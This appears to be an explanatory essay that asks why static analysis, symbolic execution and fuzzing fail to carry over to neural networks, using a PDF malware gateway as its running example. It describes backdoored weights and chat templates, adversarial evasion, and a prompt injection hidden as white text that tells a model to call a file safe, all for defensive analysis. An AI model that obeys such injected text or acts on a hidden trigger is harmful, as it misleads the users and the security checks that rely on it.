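# Assessing the security of AI-based software from inside the model: why static analysis, symbolic execution and fuzzing do not carry over

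## What AI-based software is made of, and how ordinary software is checked

In AI-based software, a trained model does part of the work and programmers write the rest as instructions. The trained part, or learned component, is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A training procedure fits these weights to example data. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data, useful where people have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm to compute one from the other. It adds that developers nearly always embed a network in a larger system.

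Security assessors have three well-tried automated techniques for ordinary code. Static analysis examines the code without running it, symbolic execution turns the paths through the code into formulas and solves them, and fuzzing runs the code on very large numbers of malformed inputs. Researchers developed all three for written instructions, so whether they work on a network depends on what a network is and what the techniques need from a program.

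### A mail gateway with a network inside

A mail gateway, the server that checks a company's incoming mail, can combine ordinary code with a neural network. When a PDF arrives as an attachment, ordinary code called the parser opens the file and finds its parts. The neural network takes numbers that describe those parts and computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the file is to be malicious. Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold and delivers the message or quarantines it.

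Real gateways look much like this. SecurityWeek reported that since the end of 2019 Google has paired a custom document analyser for each file type with a deep-learning model, in a scanner that handles more than 300 billion attachments a week. Gmail also uses a network called Magika at an earlier step. Magika identifies a file's type from its first, middle and last 512 bytes, which determines which specialised malware scanner gets the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines this network.

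The network in such a system depends heavily on the code in front of it. A PDF consists mostly of numbered objects that refer to one another, and one object can instruct the reader program to run a script stored in another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, built a classifier that turns these objects and references into a graph and feeds the graph to a network. It reached 99.93% accuracy on their baseline dataset and 96.62% on an extended one. But malicious PDFs are often malformed on purpose, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which every parser failed on hundreds of malware samples. When the parser fails, a classifier that relies on it has nothing to score. (Liu and colleagues wrote their own parser to get round this.)

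### What a network computes

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds another list of weights b, and applies a fixed function f to the result. The layer's output, f(Ax + b), is the input of the next layer. The function f has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. A common choice is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The intermediate values that the layers output are called the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

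Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example of a neural network small enough to work through by hand. The first layer takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The second layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third. For the inputs 7 and 5, the activations are 2, 5 and 0, and the output is 7. For 3 and 5, the activations are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. A few lines of algebra prove that the network always computes the larger of its two inputs.

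Bollig then keeps the same wiring and changes the weights to values like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. The inputs 3 and 2 now give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. The outputs look like roughly the maximum of the two inputs, but this isn't apparent from the weights, and it is hard to say what the function is for. This network has only thirteen numbers, while practical networks have millions and large language models have billions.

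A network used as a classifier must produce an output that software can turn into a decision. For a yes-or-no question, the last layer often maps its result to a number between 0 and 1, and the surrounding code compares that number with a threshold, as in the gateway.

Language models use a transformer, a larger arrangement of the same parts. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Attention then moves information between positions. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into fractions that add up to one, multiplies each value by its fraction, and adds the results to the token's vector. Layers like the ones above then process each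 vector separately. The model repeats these two steps many times, then multiplies the last token's vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by dividing e raised to each score by the sum of all such terms. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A gateway might use such a model to read the text of a message and its attachments.

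### Three attacks on the learned component

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. Nasr and colleagues changed 13 bytes of a malware file and evaded Magika in 90% of cases, which let them send malware through Gmail.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A gateway network with a backdoor might catch malware as well as any other network, but score a malicious file as harmless if it carries a particular author name.

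Prompt injection means putting instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker could hide white text on a white page of a PDF, instructing the model to report the file as safe.

None of these attacks requires a mistake in the gateway's written code, but the file that stores a model's weights can also contain ordinary malicious code.

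### A ten-line parser and its flaw

The parser can also fail in a much older way. The following C function, which reads a document's title, contains a mistake that is common in real software. The file format is simplified for the example (a real PDF has no length byte after its opening characters).

```c
 1  int read_title(const unsigned char *file, size_t size) {
 2      char title[64];
 3      if (size < 5) return -1;
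 4      if (file[0] != '%' || file[1] != 'P' ||
 5          file[2] != 'D' || file[3] != 'F') return -1;
 6      size_t n = file[4];            /* title length: 0 to 255 */
 7      if (n > size - 5) return -1;   /* title must fit in the file */
 8      for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) title[i] = file[5 + i];
 9      return store_title(title, n);
10  }
```

Line 2 reserves 64 bytes for the title. Line 6 reads the title's length from the file, so whoever sent the file controls it. Line 7 checks that the title fits in the file, but no line checks that it fits in the 64 bytes. If the length is 65 or more, line 8 writes past the end of the array, overwriting whatever the program stores next to it. This is a buffer overflow, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use one to run their own code.

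Virus scanners have had this flaw too. In June 2025 the open-source scanner ClamAV fixed a buffer overflow in its PDF parser, which ClamAV (2025) described as a possible route to remote code execution. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-20260* (2025) attributes the overflow to incorrect memory allocation during PDF processing and notes that an attacker only had to submit a crafted PDF for scanning.

### Static analysis: bounding the index

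A static analyser can find the flaw by working out a range for each variable. After line 6, n lies between 0 and 255, because those are the only values a byte can hold. Line 7 compares n with the file size, which has no useful upper limit, so n's range stays the same. In line 8, i starts at 0, only grows, and stays below n, so i lies between 0 and 254 at each write. The array's legal positions run only from 0 to 63, so the analyser reports a possible overflow.

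The program never runs during this analysis. *Structural abstract interpretation, A formal study using Coq* (2008) works through a similar loop that takes at least a thousand operations to execute but fewer than ten steps to reason about. The general theory behind the method is abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with simpler descriptions such as intervals. A loop could still keep the analyser making small updates forever, so the method includes widening, which *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes as a way to approximate the limit of the iterations efficiently.

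If a programmer adds a line that rejects any n above 64, the range of n shrinks to 0–64 and the range of i to 0–63. The same analysis then proves that no file can make line 8 overflow.

### Symbolic execution: solving for the bad file

Symbolic execution produces an actual file that triggers the flaw. It runs the function with symbols in place of input values and records the conditions an input must meet to follow each path through the code. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives a minimal example in which the code sets y to 2x and then tests whether y equals 12. The condition is 2x = 12, and a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or shows that none exist, returns x = 6.

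In the parser, write b₀ to b₄ for the first five bytes and s for the file size. To reach line 8 with i = 64, an input must satisfy

s ≥ 5, b₀b₁b₂b₃ = "%PDF", b₄ ≤ s − 5, and b₄ > 64.

One solution is b₄ = 65 and s = 70. So the attacker's file is the four opening characters, then a byte with the value 65, then any 65 bytes.

Symbolic execution is precise, but it may have to follow a very large number of paths. The loop in line 8 alone has a manageable 256 outcomes, one for each value of n. But Bailey and Nicholas point out that file parsers often test many input bytes independently, and each test can double the number of paths, so twenty tests can produce 2²⁰, or about a million. The solver also struggles with non-linear and floating-point arithmetic. Engineers therefore often run the program on a real input to choose a path, negate one of the conditions met along it, and solve only for the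 neighbouring path. Despite these limits, *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) reports that the technique revealed nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed these bugs.

### Fuzzing: breaking files until the parser crashes

Unlike symbolic execution, fuzzing needs no formulas. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes the standard loop. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes it at random (for example, by flipping bits or inserting blocks) and runs the program on the result. If the run takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the input.

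If the fuzzer starts with a valid 200-byte file whose title has 5 characters, flipping one bit of the fifth byte changes the recorded title length from 5 to 69. Line 7 then lets the file through, and line 8 writes five bytes too many. Starting from random bytes is much harder, because only one file in about 4.3 billion begins with the right four characters. The branch record helps here because the code checks the characters one after another. Each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. If the fuzzer changes the right byte each time, it needs at most 256 tries per byte, or about a thousand in all.

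A C program may not crash when it writes five bytes to memory it shouldn't touch, so developers compile it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at the first illegal write. *Orion* (2025) concludes that fuzzing suits only code in which an invalid state can cause an observable failure.

Where that holds, fuzzing works very well. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, credit OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, with finding tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 with almost no false alarms. One of these bugs was another overflow in ClamAV, in its parser for the OLE2 file format. ClamAV fixed it in January 2025. But a fuzzing run that finds no bugs does not prove that the software has none. The PDF overflow affected only installations whose file-size limit was 1,024 megabytes or more, and a fuzzer that tries small files at high speed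 would probably never have triggered it.

### Sound and complete

Two words describe how far an assessor can rely on a tool that claims to prove things.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) describes a sound analysis as one that never accepts an incorrect program. The interval analysis above is sound because, although it may raise false alarms, it will not certify the ten-line parser while the overflow is there.

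A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Exhaustive symbolic execution is complete for the ten-line parser because the loop has finitely many outcomes and the solver can decide each one. Interval analysis is incomplete, as shown by a program that copies n into m and then writes to title[n − m]. The index is always 0, so the code is safe. But the analyser tracks only that n and m each lie between 0 and 255, not that they are equal, so it calculates that the index could be anywhere from −255 to 255 and raises a false alarm.

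No tool can be sound and complete for all programs. Baldoni and colleagues note that exhaustive symbolic execution achieves both for decidable questions, but is unlikely to scale beyond small applications.

### What the techniques need from a program

The three techniques relied on four properties of the parser. Ordinary code has these properties so often that they are easy to overlook, but each must also hold for a neural network if the techniques are to carry over.

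1. A stated property. Every write to the array must land between positions 0 and 63. Nobody had to write this rule for the parser, since it follows from the C language. Cordeiro and colleagues give the form that verifiers of neural networks typically use: for every input x that meets a condition P, the output f(x) meets a condition Q. For "this PDF is malicious", nobody has a Q to write down.

2. Operations that an analysis can summarise without losing the property. The interval from 0 to 255 throws away almost everything about the file, yet it keeps the one fact that matters for the overflow. The false alarm over n − m shows what happens when a summary drops the fact that matters.

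3. Paths that an analysis can separate. Each test in the parser divides all possible files into two groups, and a short formula describes each group. If the groups become too numerous, or their formulas too hard to solve, symbolic execution stalls.

4. A visible failure, with a signal of progress towards it. A crash needs no expert to interpret it, and newly reached branches lead the fuzzer towards code it hasn't tried.

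The signal of progress is perhaps the easiest of these to do without. Vikram had AI coding agents write programs that generate valid test files for seven Java libraries. With these generators, guidance from branch coverage typically raised coverage by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant. Knowledge of the input format had largely replaced the feedback. But the agents got that knowledge by reading the source code of the program under test, and there is nothing comparable to read in a network's weights.

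## Flaws in the code and flaws in the weights

The overflow in the ten-line parser and a backdoor in the gateway's network are both security flaws, but an assessor has to look for them in different places. In February 2026 Microsoft described this division for language models, which consist of weights and the code that turns those weights into outputs. An attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code added to a model is ordinary malware, and Microsoft recommends traditional software security practices and malware scanning as the first line of defence. In model poisoning, the attacker instead trains a backdoor into the weights, which requires no malicious code.

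Microsoft is writing about deliberate tampering, but the division also applies to accidental flaws. A programmer can make a mistake in the code that loads a model, for example, whereas Magika's tendency to misjudge slightly altered malware is a flaw in its weights.

### Model files that run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, saves models by default with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out. Some of these instructions import and call functions, so whoever writes the file can choose a function that runs commands on the computer as soon as someone loads the model.

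Conventional tools can look for this. PickleScan, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face relies on, reads the instructions without running them and compares the imported functions with a list of dangerous ones. This simple static analysis has gaps. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), a report by a software security company, describes three. In two of them, a misleading file extension or a wrong checksum made PickleScan fail with an error, while PyTorch loaded the file anyway. In the third, PickleScan labelled an import closely related to a listed one "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". PickleScan's maintainers fixed all three in September 2025, about two months after JFrog reported them.

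In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps systematically. They found 22 routes by which five AI libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner. The scanners were weak because they relied on incomplete lists of dangerous functions and file types. Their results don't count against static analysis, which the researchers themselves used. They traced the calls from each library's public loading functions down to pickle with CodeQL, a conventional static analyser, and then checked the results by hand.

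A company can avoid the problem by accepting only safetensors, a format that stores numbers and has no instructions to carry out.

### Memory errors in inference engines

Even a file that holds only data needs a program to parse it. For model weights, that program is the inference engine, which loads the weights and runs the model. One of the best-known engines, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++ and reads GGUF files, which hold a model's weights and settings. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a mistake in the llama.cpp function that calculates how much memory a block of weights needs. For certain dimensions, the function returned a figure like 4 megabytes when the true size was in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

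The cause is integer overflow. A 64-bit number wraps round to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If a file declares 2⁶² + 2²⁰ weights of four bytes each, the total is 2⁶⁴ + 2²² bytes, but the computer keeps only the 2²², or about 4 megabytes. The engine then uses too small a size for the block and can write past the end of the block's memory, as the ten-line parser did.

Other engines have had similar flaws. Ollama, which also runs GGUF models, used the size and position that a file declared for its weights without checking them, and read past the end of a buffer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, the leaked memory could include API keys (passwords for online services), system prompts and other users' conversations. Some attacks don't need a malicious model. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes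 an overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer that an attacker could trigger with crafted text. In vLLM, an engine for servers, the error message for an invalid image revealed a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, this reduced the guesses an attacker needed to locate the program's memory from 4 billion to about 8. Combined with an overflow in an image decoder, the leak could let an attacker run code on the server.

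All three techniques work as well here as they did on the ten-line parser. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, explains this using the idea of an oracle, which decides whether a test has exposed wrong behaviour. For memory errors, the oracle is "crash or no crash". Czarniak recommends that companies keep conventional code scanning as their baseline even when they add AI agents to search for bugs.

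### The same code with different numbers

A backdoor in the weights can leave all of this code untouched. To see why, shrink the gateway's network to a single unit with two inputs. The first, s, is a number between 0 and 1 for how suspicious the file's contents look. The second, t, is 1 if the file carries a particular author name and 0 otherwise. One line of C computes the score:

```c
score = relu(w1 * s + w2 * t);
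```

In the clean model, w1 is 1 and w2 is 0, so the score is s. In the poisoned model, w2 is −1. The two models give the same score to every file without the author name. If a malicious file with s = 0.9 carries the name, the clean model scores it 0.9, but the poisoned model computes ReLU(0.9 − 1) = 0, so the gateway delivers it.

The code is identical byte for byte in both cases. If a static analyser proves that the line is memory-safe, the proof holds for both models. A fuzzer that monitors crashes and new branches in the interpreter code also has no basis for distinguishing them. If a programmer had written this backdoor as code, the code would test for the author name and then return zero, and symbolic execution would follow that as a separate path. The network has only a multiplication, which happens for every file.

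A weight of −1 is also a legal value, and it might be sensible if the name belonged to the company's own accountant. An analyst can give a verifier the weights along with the code, but must also specify which scores are wrong, because the C language doesn't define that. The toy model has labelled inputs and only two weights, whereas the backdoor in a real network may be spread over a great many unlabelled weights.

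In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) demonstrated the problem by training a language model to leak a secret. Its safetensors file was safe to load even though the model behaved maliciously when run. They argue that no scanner can detect such behaviour before the trigger appears. That is fair for scanners that look for malicious code, but too strong in general, because Microsoft has built a scanner that recovers some triggers from the model itself.

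### A backdoor in the architecture

Flaws in the code and flaws in the weights are harder to tell apart when an attacker changes the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the architecture that survives retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports a later experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, compared with under 2% for a backdoor in the weights.

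An assessor can treat such a backdoor mostly as a flaw in the code. The architecture is a graph of operations, and an extra branch in the graph is a bit like an extra instruction in a program. An analyser can compare the graph in the delivered file with the intended design. The comparison has to use the delivered file because a compromised export tool can add a branch after the developers have reviewed their source code. This works better than relying on reviewers, only 37% of whom noticed the added part in a study that Childress and colleagues cite. But it requires a trustworthy reference design, and it can miss logic that an attacker has spread over many layers.

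Static analysis can sometimes go further and prove that a whole class of backdoor is absent. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that copy data between users in the same batch. To rule this out, they also built a checker for an exact property, that each user's output depends only on that user's input.

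The checker numbers the users and follows their data through the graph. For every value, it records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). Combining data from users 1 and 3 gives (1, 3), and the checker detects the mixing because the two numbers differ. Weights belong to no user and start with the label (+∞, −∞), so combining them with user 2's data leaves (2, 2) unchanged. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, no user's data can influence another user's output.

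Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of such leaks and found possible leaks in 269. These looked accidental. The models used an operation that compresses numbers according to the smallest and largest value in the whole batch, so one user's data could slightly affect everyone else's results. The checker reached no verdict on the remaining 1,050 files because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph. Each proof covers only the input sizes that the researchers checked. Still, these are proofs about neural networks, and they were possible because nobody had to define a correct answer to a user's question.

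### Tampered templates and tokenizers

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text format a model expects. It usually comes in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the new lines put the attacker's instructions ahead of the normal prompt. Otherwise the prompt was unchanged. In one test the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instructions were to make plausible errors. Average accuracy across eighteen models fell from 90% to 15%, although the researchers hadn't changed the weights. The altered files passed Hugging Face's security scans.

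Templates can also exploit conventional software flaws. *VU#915947* (2026), an advisory from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, records that the inference engine SGLang ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* traces the flaw to one function and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. A sandbox fixes this flaw but doesn't stop the hidden instructions, which use only normal template features.

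Fogel and colleagues argue that static code analysis cannot detect their attack, because the harm depends on how the model interprets the inserted text. This seems only half right, since they also propose a scanner for templates that add instructions when the user's message contains a fixed phrase. They report that it would have flagged both of the poisoned files they considered. Symbolic execution should also work well on such a small program, since solving the new condition would produce the trigger phrase. Neither method can distinguish an attack from a company's legitimate safety notice. Comparing the template line by line with the provider's original has the same limitation, because companies often customise their templates. Attackers can also disguise the pattern that a scanner looks for.

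The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, combines code with a table of data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a tampered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split, and that an adapter, a small set of added weights, can change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same. It recommends digital signatures and hashes, short fingerprints of a file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the released file was harmless.

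*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack that would get past such a check. Developers sometimes transplant one model's vocabulary into another model. The attacker prepares a donor model that passes its usual tests, but after the transplant the combined model can fill a 256-token answer with one token of the attacker's choice. The flaw is in the weights and appears only after the transplant, so the developer has to test the combined model.

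### Vulnerable code and wrong tool calls

Code written by a language model can be checked with the same tools as any other code. If a model writes the ten-line parser, static analysis will find the overflow just as it would in a programmer's work. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, a coding agent with a poisoned template added a script from the attacker's server to a web page without telling the developer. No component of the agent software flagged the change, but a conventional scanner could have checked the page for scripts from unapproved addresses.

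When a model calls a tool, for example to delete a file or send a message, it only outputs a request. Ordinary code carries out the request and can check it first. Czarniak recommends fixed policy rules for this check, along with isolated containers and short-lived credentials that work only for the current task. These controls limit the damage whether a bad call came from a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake.

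They are less useful when a request is well formed and permitted but still wrong, such as one to delete last year's invoices instead of last year's drafts. Czarniak says that flaws in authorisation and business logic are similarly hard to confirm automatically, because the test depends on unwritten intentions. Scanning the output also doesn't change the model, which may write the same overflow again.

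### No line to patch

The OSV record places llama.cpp's tokenizer overflow at line 3036 of a particular file, where a programmer can correct the comparison and a reviewer can read the change. Local patches sometimes fail. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an integer overflow in the GGUF loader that llama.cpp's developers fixed in July 2025, but they missed some areas. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a similar bug in the same file that still let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. Even so, the developers could see what they had changed in the first fix and add what they had missed.

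The toy network can also be repaired locally, by setting w2 back to 0. In a large network, nobody may know which weights to change, so the usual remedy is to train the model further on examples of the right behaviour. This can cause new errors. Suppose the toy network's owner retrains it on malicious files that carry the author name, each with s = 0.5 and a correct score of 1. The weights w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5 fit these examples perfectly. But with these weights, a harmless file with the same author name and s = 0.1 scores 0.6, so a gateway with a threshold of 0.5 will quarantine it.

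Large models have the same problem on a bigger scale, because training adjusts many weights at once and those weights also help process other inputs. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2026 finding by Betley and colleagues that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Retraining may also fail to remove the flaw, as Microsoft notes it did in Anthropic's experiments with backdoored models.

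Checking the repair is also harder. A reviewer of a code patch can concentrate on the changed lines and whatever depends on them, but comparing a model's files before and after retraining may show millions of small numerical changes without showing which behaviours they affect. The owner has to test the whole model again or go back to an older version and accept its weaknesses.

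## The missing specification

An assessor who wants to prove something about the gateway's network needs a specification. This is an exact statement of what the network must or must not do, and somebody has to write it.

### A rule for buffers and a rule for malware

"Never write past the end of this array" is a sensible rule for any program. For the ten-line parser, it applies to every file anyone could send, and an analyser can check it without a definition of a title.

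"Flag every malicious PDF" is different, because whether a PDF is malicious depends on what happens when somebody opens it. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) had to open altered malware files in a sandbox with Windows XP and an old version of Adobe Reader to find out whether they still did harm. A formula over bytes would have to predict the result of such a run for every possible file, and the result might differ in another PDF reader.

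Bollig describes the same difficulty with pictures of dogs and cats. It is extremely hard to define mathematically whether a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so probably wouldn't need a neural network. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso make the same point about networks in general: people use them exactly when they have no logical specification. Training examples give the right answer only for the files in the dataset, and an attacker will send a different file.

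Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, properties that are exact enough to prove and that a good network ought to have.

### Local robustness

The most widely studied substitute, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), is local robustness. Take an input x₀ with the correct label c, choose a distance ε, and require that

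for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = c.

The bars stand for a distance, such as the largest change to any single number or how many numbers changed. A verifier either finds an x that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

This formula avoids defining malware by taking the label of one known file and extending it to the file's neighbours. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) states the underlying assumption that every point in the region has the same true class. That's reasonable for photographs, since people see the same car after tiny changes to the pixels, but distance is a poor guide for malware. Nasr and colleagues note that people judge what an altered image shows, whereas a file either does harm or doesn't. A malicious file with a thousand changed bytes is still malware if it still works.

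A backdoor can also pass this test. The poisoned toy network scores a file as ReLU(s − t), where s stands for suspicious contents and t for the attacker's author name. For a malicious file with s = 0.9 and t = 0, changing each number by at most 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This is above the gateway's threshold of 0.5, so the network is provably robust around this file. But adding the author name changes t by 1, ten times the permitted change, and the score drops to 0.

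The proof also covers values like t = 0.05, which no real file can have. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between real objects and the numbers that represent them.

### Rules over physical quantities

Engineers can sometimes write better rules when the inputs have a physical meaning. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

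*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for such networks, defines ten properties for them. The third applies when all of these conditions hold:

- the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the drone's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the drone
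- the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's at least 960.

In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks tested.

Even these engineers could get a specification wrong. Their second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

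These rules do not account for an attacker who tampers with the inputs. If someone feeds the drone a false position for the other aircraft, a network that satisfies all ten rules can still give disastrous advice. The rules also cover only selected situations, so a backdoor could be active in the others.

### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal and colleagues suggest tolerating rare failures. They argue in words, but one way to write the idea is to draw an input x from D, the distribution of inputs that the network meets in practice, and require that

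P(label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − η,

where η is the failure rate that the assessor will accept. If a network lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs, they argue, it may be reasonable to call it robust.

This makes sense for accidents, but attackers don't draw their files at random from D. Suppose one file in ten million carries the author name that triggers a backdoor. A network that behaves well on all other files meets the requirement with η set at one in a million, yet an attacker who knows the name can trigger it every time. An assessor who tests random files would need about ten million to see the name once.

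### A proof around every test file

Suppose the gateway reduces each PDF to 3,514 yes-or-no features, as Chen and colleagues' classifier did. Each feature records whether a particular path, or chain of references between objects, occurs in the file. The distance between two files is the number of features on which they differ. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that, for every test file, malicious or harmless, the classifier gives the file's correct label to all files within a distance of 20.

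An attacker now adds the malicious script from a known piece of malware to a harmless annual report. The report has many pages, fonts and bookmarks, so the new file differs from the nearest malicious test file in 400 features. None of the proofs about malware apply to it, so the classifier can label it harmless without contradicting them. When someone opens the file, it does the same harm as the original malware.

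If the annual report was itself one of the harmless test files, and the script changes only six features, the new file lies well inside the proved region around the report, so the proof guarantees that the classifier will label the malware harmless. The proof is valid, but it was wrong to assume that everything close to a harmless file is harmless.

Chen and colleagues' experiments went similarly, although they chose their properties more carefully. They applied the properties only to malicious files and measured the distance between two PDFs by the number of top-level branches that differ. Adding pages then counts as one change, even though it can flip up to 1,195 features. They trained one network to keep classifying a file as malicious whatever an attacker deleted from one branch or inserted into one. They proved this for 99.68% of the malicious test files for deletions and 91.86% for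 insertions.

They then attacked the network with changes that these properties didn't cover. An automated search that could alter several branches found an evasive version of every malicious file it started from, and the altered files still did harm when run in the sandbox. The smallest successful change affected 159 features. In a separate test, the researchers put malicious content into a harmless document, and the network missed all 250 of the resulting files.

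### The argument against verification

These failures suggest a general argument:

1. A verifier proves only the formula that someone gives it.
2. A proof shows that a network is secure only if the formula requires the right output for every input an attacker could send.
3. For tasks like detecting malware, nobody can write such a formula.
4. So no proof can show that a network is secure at these tasks.

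The first premise is true by definition. The third seems right for malware and photographs, but not for everything people might want from a network. ACAS Xu could be compared against a lookup table, and the checker for leaks between users in a batch worked without determining whether an answer was correct.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because an assessor may want less than a proof of complete security. Conventional tools don't provide such a proof either. For example, a parser that never writes past the end of its array could still store the wrong title.

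### Partial specifications

Chen and colleagues' results are also good evidence that partial specifications are useful. Their normally trained network had 99.95% accuracy, but they couldn't prove the insertion property for a single malicious test file. Training for the two properties raised the share of files with a proof and also made evasion harder. To get every file past the network, the automated search had to change up to 475 features instead of 133. The training also raised the false alarm rate on harmless files from 0.07% to 0.56%.

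The rule about the array covers only one kind of fault, but it does so for every possible file, whereas local robustness applies only to files close to the chosen ones. An attacker can therefore use a file further away.

Some partial specifications do cover all inputs. Bollig gives a formula for fairness, under which two loan applications that differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, must get the same decision. An assessor could replace gender with the author name and require that

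for all x and x′ that differ only in the author name, label(x) = label(x′).

This would expose the toy backdoor. But the assessor has to suspect the author name in advance, and can't apply the rule to every feature at once, because some features have to affect the verdict. Rules that compare two arbitrary inputs are also harder to prove, since the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network. *Reluplex* proved a global version of robustness this way, but only on small networks.

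### A second model as oracle

If nobody can write the formula, perhaps another model can replace it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this inside a formal proof. It represents real-world changes with a generative model g, a network that produces altered versions of an input. In simplified form, the property is that label(g(x₀, z)) = c for every setting z in a chosen range. This can describe realistic changes that no simple distance captures. But the work acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as g. If g never produces a certain kind of change, the proof doesn't cover it.

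A second model can also act as an oracle in testing, by judging whether each of the first model's answers is correct. Its verdicts are less reliable evidence of failure than a crash, and when real failures are rare, even a small error rate can make most reported failures false. Suppose an assessor runs a million files through the gateway, which misjudges 100 of them, and the oracle independently misjudges 1%. The two models will disagree on about 10,100 files. Only about 99 of these are real failures, so someone has to check roughly a hundred reports to find each one.

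Unlike a false alarm, a mistake that both models make gives the assessor nothing to check, because the models agree. This is a realistic worry. Huang and colleagues note that an adversarial example for one network often fools another with a different architecture, even one trained on different data. Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset could also share a backdoor.

For malware, a sandbox is probably a better oracle than a second model because it observes what a file does. Chen and colleagues' sandbox still missed 5 of 500 known malicious files. A sandbox also tests one file at a time, so it can't supply a formula that covers all files.

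### Better specification languages

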